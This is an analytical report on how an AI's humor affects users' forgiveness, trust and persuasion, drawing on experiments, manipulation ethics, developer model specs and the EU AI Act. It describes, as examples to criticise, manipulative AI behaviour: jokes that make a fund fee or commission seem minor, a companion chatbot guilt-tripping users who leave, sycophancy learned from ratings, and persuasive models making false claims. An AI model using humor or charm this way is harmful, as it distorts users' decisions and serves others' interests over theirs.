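Readers of the funny backpack disclosure felt psychologically closer to the author, even though the disclosure's purpose was to tell them that the author was a machine. This closeness statistically accounted for their greater interest in buying. The questions about closeness included whether the author might share the reader's tastes and values.

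This may do little harm in a burger ad, because who made the ad reveals almost nothing about the burger. It would matter more in a restaurant review, because readers want to know what a diner thought of the food, and an AI has never eaten there. A joke that made the reviewer seem like one of them could make readers less inclined to discount the review, even though they knew an AI wrote it.

### Is it harmless to forgive an AI?

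A customer who forgives a chatbot for recommending a sweater in the wrong color loses very little, since the mistake is easy to see and they can return the sweater. Forgiving a wrong dose of medicine is riskier. Even if the AI corrects itself in time, the patient has learned that it can get doses wrong and has good reason to check the next one.

People can forgive someone and still remember how reliable they are. They forgive a friend who is always late, for example, but still tell them a film starts half an hour earlier than it does. A joke about an AI's error is risky because it might make the user less cautious as well as less angry.

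Suppose an AI gets 5 figures in every 100 wrong, and the user always spots a wrong figure when they check it. After catching a mistake, a wary user might check 60 of the next 100 figures at random, which would let 2 errors through on average. If a joke about the mistake reassured the user enough that they checked only 20, an average of 4 errors would get through, twice as many, even though the AI was no less accurate.

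Some of the findings give reason to worry that joking makes an AI seem more capable than it is. Xiao Mei seemed more intelligent to people who saw it joke that it was "not intelligent at all", even though both groups had just seen it give the same wrong answer. Self-deprecating jokes between people can also make an admitted weakness seem less true. The hotel robot that made a self-enhancing joke seemed more expert, but the joke did not make it any faster. A suitable joke shows some skill with language, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot knows about VR glasses.

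Forgiving an AI's mistakes can also be reasonable. In the newsletter article, Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School argues that people judge AI too harshly for failing at easy tasks and overlook the harder ones where it is more useful. A joke that keeps someone from giving up on a good AI after one silly mistake could therefore improve their decision. Anger may also make it harder to think carefully. Kobel and Groeppel-Klein report that the relief humor brings makes it easier for customers to assess the situation afterwards, so a calmer user might check the next answer more carefully.

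None of the experiments on service failures reports whether people checked the AI's next answer or acted on it. The closest measures are intentions to keep using the AI, but someone can intend to use a chatbot every day and still check everything it says. Yang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *Humor Touch*, proposed two laboratory experiments on jokes after chatbot failures of varying severity, but they too chose satisfaction as the outcome.

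Most of the experiments also relied on imagined failures. People read a chat or watched a video and said how they would feel, without having lost any time or money. Seo's participants did type to a real chatbot, but they were not going to receive a T-shirt. A real loss might make a joke more irritating, and might also make people check what the AI says more carefully.

Researchers could test whether forgiveness makes people careless by giving them a task with real money at stake and an AI that makes a known number of errors. The AI would admit its first error either plainly or with a joke, and its apology would be equally full in both versions. The researchers would then count how many later answers people checked, how many errors they caught and how many correct answers they rejected.

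## Does humor make an AI more persuasive?

Humor probably doesn't make an AI much more persuasive in a single conversation, though hardly any experiments have varied humor alone while an AI tried to persuade someone. Much larger studies have found that AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of information. Experiments on warmth, small talk and conversational style have had mixed results. People also seem to argue less with an AI than with a person, so there may be less resistance for humor to reduce.

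### Experiments that varied an AI's humor

One of the closest tests is the ten-day trial in which people exercised more with a joking chatbot, but that chatbot was encouraging them rather than arguing for something they doubted. The joke about an advertisement's AI author made people more interested in buying a backpack, but they never talked with the AI.

In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) varied the humor in AI-written stories about older people struggling to keep up healthy habits. Thirty-one adults aged 61 to 82 each read four stories, two of them gently humorous. Humor could make the stories more engaging, but by itself it did not increase readers' empathy for the narrator or make the narrator easier to relate to. Participants rated their enjoyment of humor at 6.3 out of 7 on average, so a dislike of jokes can't explain this result. However, they thought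 they were reading posts by other older adults, so the study provides little evidence of how people respond to a machine that jokes. It also measured reactions to the stories, not whether anyone changed a habit or belief.

The most favorable result comes from *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* (Ushijima, Satake and Kanda, 2024), in which a security robot was meant to talk people out of cutting in line. People often ignore robots. In an earlier study, about half of 160 people did not comply when a robot asked them to stop using their phones while walking.

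The researchers collected 500 humorous remarks and 300 ordinary ones from professional writers. Online participants imagined cutting in line in various simulated scenes, and rated how likely each humorous remark was to stop them and how uncomfortable it made them. "Look closely! A line is forming" did very well, while "Sorry, these customers are not sorted by how soon they will die" did badly. The researchers used these ratings to train a program to pick a remark that suited the scene, based on details such as whether a child was present. Its predictions were only modestly better than always guessing the average rating, with a squared error about 13% lower.

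In the final test, 350 people watched a video of someone of their own age and gender cutting in line at an exhibition. They saw the robot object twice, once with a humorous remark that the program had picked and once with an ordinary one. They rated the humorous remark as more likely to stop them, giving it an average of 5.27 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for the ordinary one. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the average effect of humor between people.

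The comparison gave humor an advantage, though, because the program picked jokes that it predicted would work, while the ordinary remarks were drawn from the five that the writers had suggested most often. The most common way to tell someone off may not be the best, so a fairer test would have picked the ordinary remarks for their predicted effect too. Some of the humorous remarks also gave people a reason to stop. "The little ones are watching too, so please set a good example!" could shame an adult into going to the back of the line without amusing them.

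Participants also only said what they would do, and they weren't waiting in a real line where they could lose their place. A field test would be difficult because few people cut in line. When the researchers had a robot guide a line at a real event, they saw fewer than one case a day. Even a field test would measure compliance rather than persuasion.

### What makes an AI persuasive?

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies that were not designed to test humor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes,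 and participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI models instructed to persuade people by giving them information moved opinions by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. No group of people moved opinions nearly as much.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
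|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers paid the debaters, who included four world champions, to study the issues beforehand and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

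The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups.

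That last figure is a correlation, and slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims it made. People enjoyed talking to the slower AI less and felt less understood by it, and both ratings fell by 6 to 7 points out of 100. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further, by nearly 12 points. Rapport may explain part of the AI's lead, but information is more likely to be the main cause. The slower AI was also less persuasive even though it seemed more human.

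The results for the human persuaders are consistent with this. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts.

The fourth experiment used real money to compare the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, raised it by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to. People who felt convinced may have given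 the AI high marks for everything, so the ratings can't show which quality led people to donate.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared methods of persuasion directly. AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people, using one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

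Many of those claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to make up information did not help it persuade people. But people were not good at spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = .05).

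### Did any of the strategies use humor?

None of the eight strategies used humor. The one closest to building rapport was "deep canvassing", in which the AI asks about the other person's views and listens before it argues. It did significantly worse than simply instructing the AI to be persuasive. This is evidence against rapport having a strong effect on persuasion, but deep canvassing may also have done worse because the AI used several of its few turns to ask questions, which a one-sentence joke wouldn't require.

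Models with only the general instruction were free to joke. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to choose, from at least 12 replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind. If funny replies had worked much better, the program could have learned to prefer them. In the open models that it helped most, it increased the number of claims by about one per conversation. However, the researchers didn't count jokes, and a model arguing about tax policy may hardly ever have produced one for the program to choose.

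The investor with $10,000 probably has more reason to worry about an adviser that lists thirty facts in favor of the fund than about one that jokes about having no salary. An AI that writes 300 words at a time can do both. In a short text message, though, a joke takes space that another fact could have filled. If each fact really adds 0.3 points, the joke has to add more than that to be worth including.

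This reasoning applies best to subjects like government policy, where there are many facts to give. Someone choosing between two brands of peppermint has few facts to weigh, so a joke could matter more.

### Does a friendly manner help?

Several experiments have varied an AI's manner instead of its method of arguing. None isolated humor, but they test the related idea that people are easier to persuade when they find an AI pleasant.

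In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) presented 407 people with a fictional city's plan to build flood barriers. Participants read the experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same counterarguments with everyone. It was warm towards about half of the participants, greeting them, praising their questions and adding emojis. For about half, it also related its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies.

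Warmth did not significantly change people's trust in the assistant or their decisions. When the assistant made no personal references, warmth made it less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than it did with the neutral assistant. An assistant that was both warm and personal was about as persuasive as one that was neither.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed more competent, and that praise may have revealed an attempt to persuade. The harm from warmth is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. People also rated the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so extra warmth may have had little effect. A self-deprecating joke from the adviser is different from praise and emojis, and might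 look less like an attempt to please.

People can even trust an AI less and still do what it asks. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse than optimistic ones did, and people found them less trustworthy and less competent. Yet people tended to give the pessimistic ones more of a virtual €10. The difference was small and borderline significant (p = .05), and giving away virtual money costs nothing.

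However, when Genç and colleagues compared individuals, those who trusted the chatbot more also gave more. The two findings are compatible because generous people may think well of anyone who raises money for animals, while a grim description of the animals' situation may prompt donations whether or not people trust the chatbot. A chatbot's average trust rating is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The result is also a reason to doubt that cheering people up always makes them more likely to comply.

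Small talk can build rapport without clearly changing what people intend to do. Pecune, Callebert and Marsella (2022), in *Designing Persuasive Food Conversational Recommender Systems With Nudging and Socially-Aware Conversational Strategies*, tested a chatbot called Cora that recommended healthy recipes. Cora made social conversation and gave its "own" opinions with some of the 106 participants, and went straight to the recipes with the others. The social version produced much more rapport (d of about 0.8), and people were more willing to use it again. They were also slightly more inclined to cook the recipes, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). With about 53 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

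One participant said Cora had more or less ignored their dietary preferences but "sounded pretty natural". A single comment is weak evidence, but it resembles the results of the experiments in which people forgave a joking chatbot for a minor mistake.

A conversational style seems to make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant one question. The assistant gave them wrong information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

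This seems to conflict with the flood barrier experiment, but participants in that experiment had read the experts' opinion before they used the assistant. People who asked the health assistant a question had nothing to compare its answer with, so they may have relied more on its conversational style. Some participants could click a button to check the answer, and those who did trusted the assistant less. A small warning icon was not enough to lower trust. If humor works in a similar way, an investor who compares the fund's fee with those of other funds should be less affected by the joke than one who relies on the adviser alone. But a conversational style includes much more than jokes, and the experiment did not test jokes separately.

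A chatbot may not need to be liked to influence people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to two chatbots, one designed to shift their moral judgments and one that served as a control. The first changed their judgments, but participants found the two about equally likable and convincing.

### Do people argue less with an AI?

Jokes between people seem to reduce objections to a message, but people may object less to an AI's messages even without jokes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote the replies for both groups and argued against each participant's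 initial view.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, which would leave little point in trying to change its mind.

The result can't be due to better arguments from the AI, because a language model wrote the replies in both groups. It is harder to establish whether people changed their minds because they argued less, since someone who is already being persuaded has less to object to. People may also give up a view about morning exercise more easily than a view about their savings.

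Research on donations points in the other direction. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, had a chatbot ask 790 people to donate to charity and found that donations depended on what people thought the chatbot was. According to Genç and colleagues, chatbots that people took for humans received more. A request for money may work differently from an argument, because refusing a person can feel rude. The chatbots of 2020 were also clumsy, so people who took one for a human may have had an unusually smooth conversation.

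If Tomaino is right, humor may have little resistance to remove. A joke can't interrupt an investor's objection to a 1.5% fee if the investor was never going to argue with an AI about it. The joke could still make the fund more appealing, as jokes did for the peppermint brands even among students who were not on guard.

It may also be hard to make people wary of an AI's attempts to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot helped people choose from a range of products, one in five of which was sponsored. More than half of them chose a sponsored product even when they knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain products. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its attempts to persuade, 41% chose one. If open promotion works that well, a company may gain little by disguising it with humor.

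The other possibility is that humor lowers people's resistance to an AI further, even though it is already low. Many people still resist. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so about half did not. In the flood barrier experiment, at least 40% of those who had approved the experts' budget kept to their decision. A joke might win over some of these people. It might also have more effect on people who have thought of few objections, because someone with only one objection has none left if they forget it.

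Whether humor makes an AI more persuasive probably depends on the decision. People asking an AI when to exercise may accept its advice so readily that a joke makes no difference. An investor deciding whether to move a pension has more reason to object, and a joke might weaken those objections.

A joke could also make people argue more with an AI. People hold back from arguing because they don't see the AI as a mind they could change, and humor may make it seem more like one. Humor can also make people suspicious, as it did one listener in the German study of a voice-based AI.

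To test how humor affects resistance to an AI's advice, researchers could tell half of the participants that their adviser is an AI and half that it is a person, have the adviser joke with half of each group, and count the objections participants raise. If people resist an AI too little for humor to matter, jokes should reduce objections to the supposed person but hardly change objections to the AI. If humor weakens resistance even when it is already low, jokes should reduce objections in both groups. If joking makes an AI seem more open to argument, people should object more to the joking AI than to the serious one.

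### Does AI persuasion carry over to everyday life?

The largest effects come from studies with paid participants. A skeptic could argue that if AI were that persuasive, the effects should be obvious by now, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons why results like theirs may not carry over to everyday life. Outside a paid study, few people may want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with an AI, and anyone hoping to persuade them has to reach them first. The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

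But the lack of an obvious change is weak evidence that AI persuades few people. Suppose a tenth of a country's population had one conversation like those in the experiments, all pushing in the same direction. Average agreement would be about 1.3 points higher at first and only 0.2 points higher ten months later. An ordinary opinion poll could easily miss changes that small. If half of the conversations pushed the other way, the average might not move at all, even though many people had changed their minds.

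People may also be more willing to have these conversations than skeptics assume. In the 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive full payment, but they stayed for seven on average. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations keep the effects from fading.

Humor may matter most for how often people come back. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive each message is. A joke that doesn't make an AI more persuasive in one conversation could therefore still increase its influence if it leads to more conversations. Some evidence supports this, as the joking exercise chatbot kept people more engaged and Cora's small talk made them more willing to use it again. If the investor consults a dull adviser once a year and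 an entertaining one every month, the entertaining one has twelve times as many chances to recommend a fund, so it could have more influence even if each recommendation is no more persuasive.

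## When does an AI's humor become manipulation?

An AI's joke is manipulative when it influences a decision by hiding or downplaying something relevant, or by making it awkward to say no. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most of their definitions would include such jokes and exclude a harmless pun. Jokes that work on people's feelings for their own good, or that mislead people unintentionally, are harder to judge.

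### What do philosophers mean by manipulation?

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised 2026) opens with a man named Irving who has failed to change a woman's mind by giving her reasons. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, though they work in very different ways. Most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

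Manipulation is sometimes defined as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means influence that changes what people do without any thought on their part, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Hardly any joke works like that, because the listener has to think to get it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed a looser definition in 2019, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An investor who laughs when an AI adviser jokes about its pay knows that the adviser was joking, but may not notice that the joke drew attention away from the fee.

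However, people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are easy to notice. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would cover these cases, but it would also cover dressing up for a job interview and almost all humor.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Robert Noggle's 1996 version includes faulty attention, which is too much focus on something that has little to do with the choice. The fee joke fits this version well, since every word of it can be true and the investor may still think about the adviser's pay instead of the fund's cost. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative without tricking anyone.

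The pressure account covers those cases. In an example by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, but it would have been "awkward and difficult". A joke can have the same effect. If the adviser asks, "You're not going to make me tell the fund manager you said no, are you?", the investor has to spoil the mood to refuse.

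Some philosophers combine trickery and pressure in one definition of manipulation. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, have given up on a strict definition. Cohen argued in 2025 that influence is more manipulative the more typical features it has, such as being hidden or exploiting a weakness. This approach seems the most useful for jokes, because many have one or two of these features but few have all of them.

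In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if doing so is likely to damage their decision-making. Trusting an adviser because they are likable is a mental shortcut, so a joke that persuades people by making the AI more likable could meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it were likely to lead people to make worse decisions.

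El-Sayed and colleagues argue that rapport can make people both more open to good arguments and easier to manipulate. Their overview of how AI builds rapport includes politeness, praise and mimicry, but not humor. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body.

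They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. If an adviser's joke distracts an investor from the fee, the adviser has, on this view, wronged the investor by interfering with their decision, even if the investor makes money. Someone who bought the fund after a fair explanation could lose money without having been manipulated.

### Four tests for a joke

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a joke:

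- Does it hide or shrink a fact that matters to the decision?
- Does it make it awkward to refuse or to ask a question?
- Does it serve someone other than the user?
- Would it still work if the AI disclosed its purpose?

The table applies them to four jokes. The answers are judgments, since nobody has tested these jokes on users.

| Joke | Shrinks a fact? | Makes refusing awkward? | Serves someone else? | Works if disclosed? |
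|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun in a neutral answer | No | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Joke that helps a frightened patient listen | Only if it hides a real danger | Usually not | No | Probably |
| Fund fee passed off in a joke | Probably | Slightly | Yes, if someone earns a commission | Probably not |
| Teasing a user who wants to leave | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the AI answers that eight minutes is about right and that after twelve "the yolk's on you". The user gets the information and isn't asked to do anything. If the pun makes the user fonder of the chatbot, the company benefits slightly, as it would from a pleasant typeface.

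A patient is too afraid of an MRI scan to take in the instructions. The AI says the scanner sounds like a washing machine full of spanners, then explains how to stop the scan at any time. The joke works on the patient's fear and gives no reason to have the scan, so anyone who counts all non-rational influence as manipulation would have to object to it. Under the trickery account, the joke is justified if the fear is out of proportion to the danger, because reducing the fear brings the patient's emotions closer to the facts and lets the patient understand the instructions.

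The same joke would be worse before an operation with a serious risk of complications, because some of the fear would be justified. Judging whether a joke like this is manipulative therefore requires knowing the medical facts. A patient who has just laughed may also find it harder to admit they're still scared, so the AI should ask.

In the fund example, the adviser states the correct fee in a joke about not being paid, but the joke may still make the fee seem less true or less serious, as jokes between people can.

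The joke could also mislead the investor about who profits. Suppose the company that runs the adviser receives a third of the fee as commission, about $50 in the first year on $10,000. The joke is true because nobody pays the software, but it suggests that the advice comes from someone with nothing to gain. Without a commission, the joke is much more innocent, and the adviser could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding, "That's about $150 in the first year."

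In the last case, a user says good night to a companion chatbot, and it replies, "Leaving already? I'll just sit here in the dark, then." The joke works like a mild guilt trip, though it doesn't hide any fact about the user's decision. Between friends, the line would be a compliment, and most users could ignore it once. A lonely person who hears something like it every night may find it harder to ignore, especially if they half believe that the chatbot minds being alone.

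### Where do the tests disagree?

Teasing a user who wants to leave passes the disclosure test because a guilt trip doesn't depend on secrecy. A chatbot that openly admitted it was joking to make the user stay might be even harder to leave. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would have to accept the teasing, but on the pressure account it is wrong because it makes leaving awkward.

Disclosure is an unreliable test for another reason. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, promoting sponsored products still worked when it was done openly, so passing the test doesn't show that people decide well. A harmless joke can also fail the test, because explaining a joke usually ruins it.

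It would be better to ask whether the user would object if they knew what the joke was for. The patient probably wouldn't mind learning that the washing machine line was meant to calm them down. The investor would mind learning that the adviser joked to distract them from the fee. The person saying good night might mind learning that the company picked the line because it made conversations longer.

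Benefit to someone else is the weakest sign of manipulation, because an honest shopkeeper profits from good advice and a relative can manipulate someone purely for that person's own good. But a commission gives a company a reason to keep a misleading joke, so the other answers then deserve a closer look. A joke that makes an important fact seem minor, or that makes it awkward to refuse, should be open to the charge of manipulation even if it passes every other test.

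### Can a model manipulate without meaning to?

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, this can teach a model to adapt to users' preferences and can encourage sycophancy, in which the model agrees with users whether or not they are right.

Something similar could happen with humor. If raters slightly prefer replies that follow bad news with a joke because those replies are nicer to read, training would make such replies more common. The model might then joke whenever it mentions a fee or a side effect, even though neither the raters nor the developer wanted anyone to overlook one. Researchers have not shown that this happens with humor.

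The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could end up with features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them. There are several ways to respond:

- Manipulation doesn't require intent, so the algorithm manipulates people.
- Manipulation does require intent, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone.
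- Technology can manipulate people, but only in a looser sense than a person can.
- Manipulation is influence without concern for whether it shows people good reasons, as Michael Klenk argues, so an algorithm can manipulate if its methods show no such concern.
- The algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent this.

Even among people, it isn't clear that manipulation has to be deliberate. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, whose extravagant gifts make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to pursue what one wants while being reckless about how one gets it.

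If manipulation required a deliberate plan, a company could avoid the charge by never checking what its training had produced. But a definition based only on effects would include too much. If a tired investor misread a clear joke, the adviser would have manipulated that investor but not the next person, who read the same words correctly. A confusing table of fees would also count as manipulation, even if the company had done its best to make it clear.

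El-Sayed and colleagues propose a definition based on what an output is likely to do, so it doesn't require a motive or proof that a particular user chose badly. It also suits AI well, because a company can show the same joke to thousands of people and measure what they understood.

Such results make a company's intentions easier to judge. If a trial shows that the fee joke makes investors underestimate the cost, and the company keeps the joke because it sells more funds, the company is knowingly misleading people, even if it was only careless before the trial.

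### Isn't charm a normal part of conversation?

Some philosophers think people are too quick to condemn manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 paper in which Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship, which may require some manipulation. She also points out that manipulated people still make their own choices. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. For example, he considers it manipulative to soothe someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly, but sees nothing wrong with doing so.

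Calling a joke manipulative may not settle whether it is wrong. Few people would complain about a nurse who jokes with a nervous patient, and it would be odd to hold a chatbot to a stricter standard when it says the same thing for the same reason.

An AI would still influence decisions if its jokes were removed. A surgeon has to describe an operation in some way, and patients may be more likely to choose it if they hear that 90% survive than that 10% die. Similarly, an adviser has to mention the fee in some tone, and a flat tone could make 1.5% sound routine, while a grave one could make it sound alarming. In the flood barrier experiment, the neutral assistant was sometimes more persuasive than the warm one.

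Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, an adviser has to use some tone, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that makes investors overlook a fee. The company could instead choose the tone that best helps them understand the fee, and that might well be a funny one.

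Charm is harder to defend in a company's chatbot than in a friend. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Two people who flirt usually both know what they are doing, and each can charm the other. But someone who asks a chatbot where to invest $10,000 expects advice that serves their interests, and can't charm the chatbot into charging less.

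An AI can also use charm in ways that a friend can't. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that it can adjust its approach to each reply, and that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice. People review hardly any of these conversations, so a misleading joke could reach many users before anyone at the company saw it. These differences are a reason to be stricter about jokes that touch on money, health or a user's wish to leave, though not to ban humor altogether.

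### How do developers' rules treat jokes?

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit". It adds that the assistant shouldn't take itself too seriously, since "it's a matrix of numbers, after all!"

The document also gives an example of a bad joke. A sad user asks how the assistant is doing, and it replies that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down. OpenAI rejects this reply because the assistant is pretending to have feelings. By that standard, the adviser's joke about its pay would be acceptable, but the companion's line about sitting in the dark probably would not.

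OpenAI tells the assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. A joke that makes an important fact seem minor comes close to these examples. But if a fund company wants the assistant to sell its fund, the agenda is the company's rather than the assistant's, so other rules have to cover that case.

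Nobody outside OpenAI can override the most basic of those rules, but developers (the companies that build products on the models) can change many others. The rule against misleading people covers withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth", but a developer can override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells its chatbot to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI treats the deflection as correct, though it warns that using a model to mislead people may still break its usage policies.

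OpenAI separately promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. A fund company that told the model to joke about fees so that investors wouldn't think about them could well violate that commitment. A company that only asked for a playful tone would not, even if the model made the same joke.

The rules on goodbyes are more specific. When a user signs off, the assistant should just say goodbye, and even "Is there anything else I can help you with?" counts as a mistake. Teasing the user for leaving would be worse. A companion app could override this default too, but not the rule against relationships that undermine a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". A single tease is unlikely to do that, but months of teasing might.

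OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how the assistant describes its capabilities and limits. Neither announcement mentions humor or manipulation.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating "good values and judgment" to relying on rules, because rigid rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It considers clear rules most useful when mistakes would have very serious consequences, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would create an incentive for manipulation.

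Most humor calls for case-by-case judgment, because the same joke can calm one patient and mislead another. A fixed rule works better for disclosing fees, since whoever earns the commission has a reason to exploit a flexible standard. The rule could require a model to state every cost once in plain words, without limiting its jokes before or after.

### Would the EU's ban cover a joke?

The European Union bans some manipulative AI outright. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, which became Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act with much the same conditions. A joke would have to meet all of them:

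- The AI uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The egg pun meets none of these conditions, and the patient's joke would normally help them make an informed decision. The fee joke is not subliminal, but it could be deceptive if it conceals a commission. Even then, it would also have to appreciably impair the investor's decision, which is hard to argue when the reply gives the correct fee.

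Causation would also be difficult to prove in any one person's case. Suppose a large trial finds that 56 of every 100 investors buy the fund after the joke and 43 of every 100 buy it after a plain reply. The trial would show that the joke produced 13 extra purchases per 100 investors, but not which buyers would have refused without it.

The harm also depends on how much money is involved and for how long. A $150 fee in one year is unlikely to count as significant, but a 1.5% fee on a whole pension for thirty years might, if the investor could have had a similar fund for much less.

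The ban's wording on intent is hard to reconcile. It applies to techniques whose "objective" or "effect" is to distort behavior, so a harmful effect seems to be enough, but the techniques must also be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. The ban would miss a habit of joking about bad news that a model picked up in training if "purposefully" refers to a designer's plan, but could cover it if the word refers to what the technique is suited to do.

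The companion's teasing shows that the ban is much narrower than the four tests. The joke puts pressure on the user and benefits the company, but staying up for another ten minutes is not significant harm. Repeated over many evenings, the teasing could cause serious harm if the user lost sleep or stopped seeing friends, but that harm would be hard to trace to a joke.

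## How serious is the risk in companion, sales and advisory settings?

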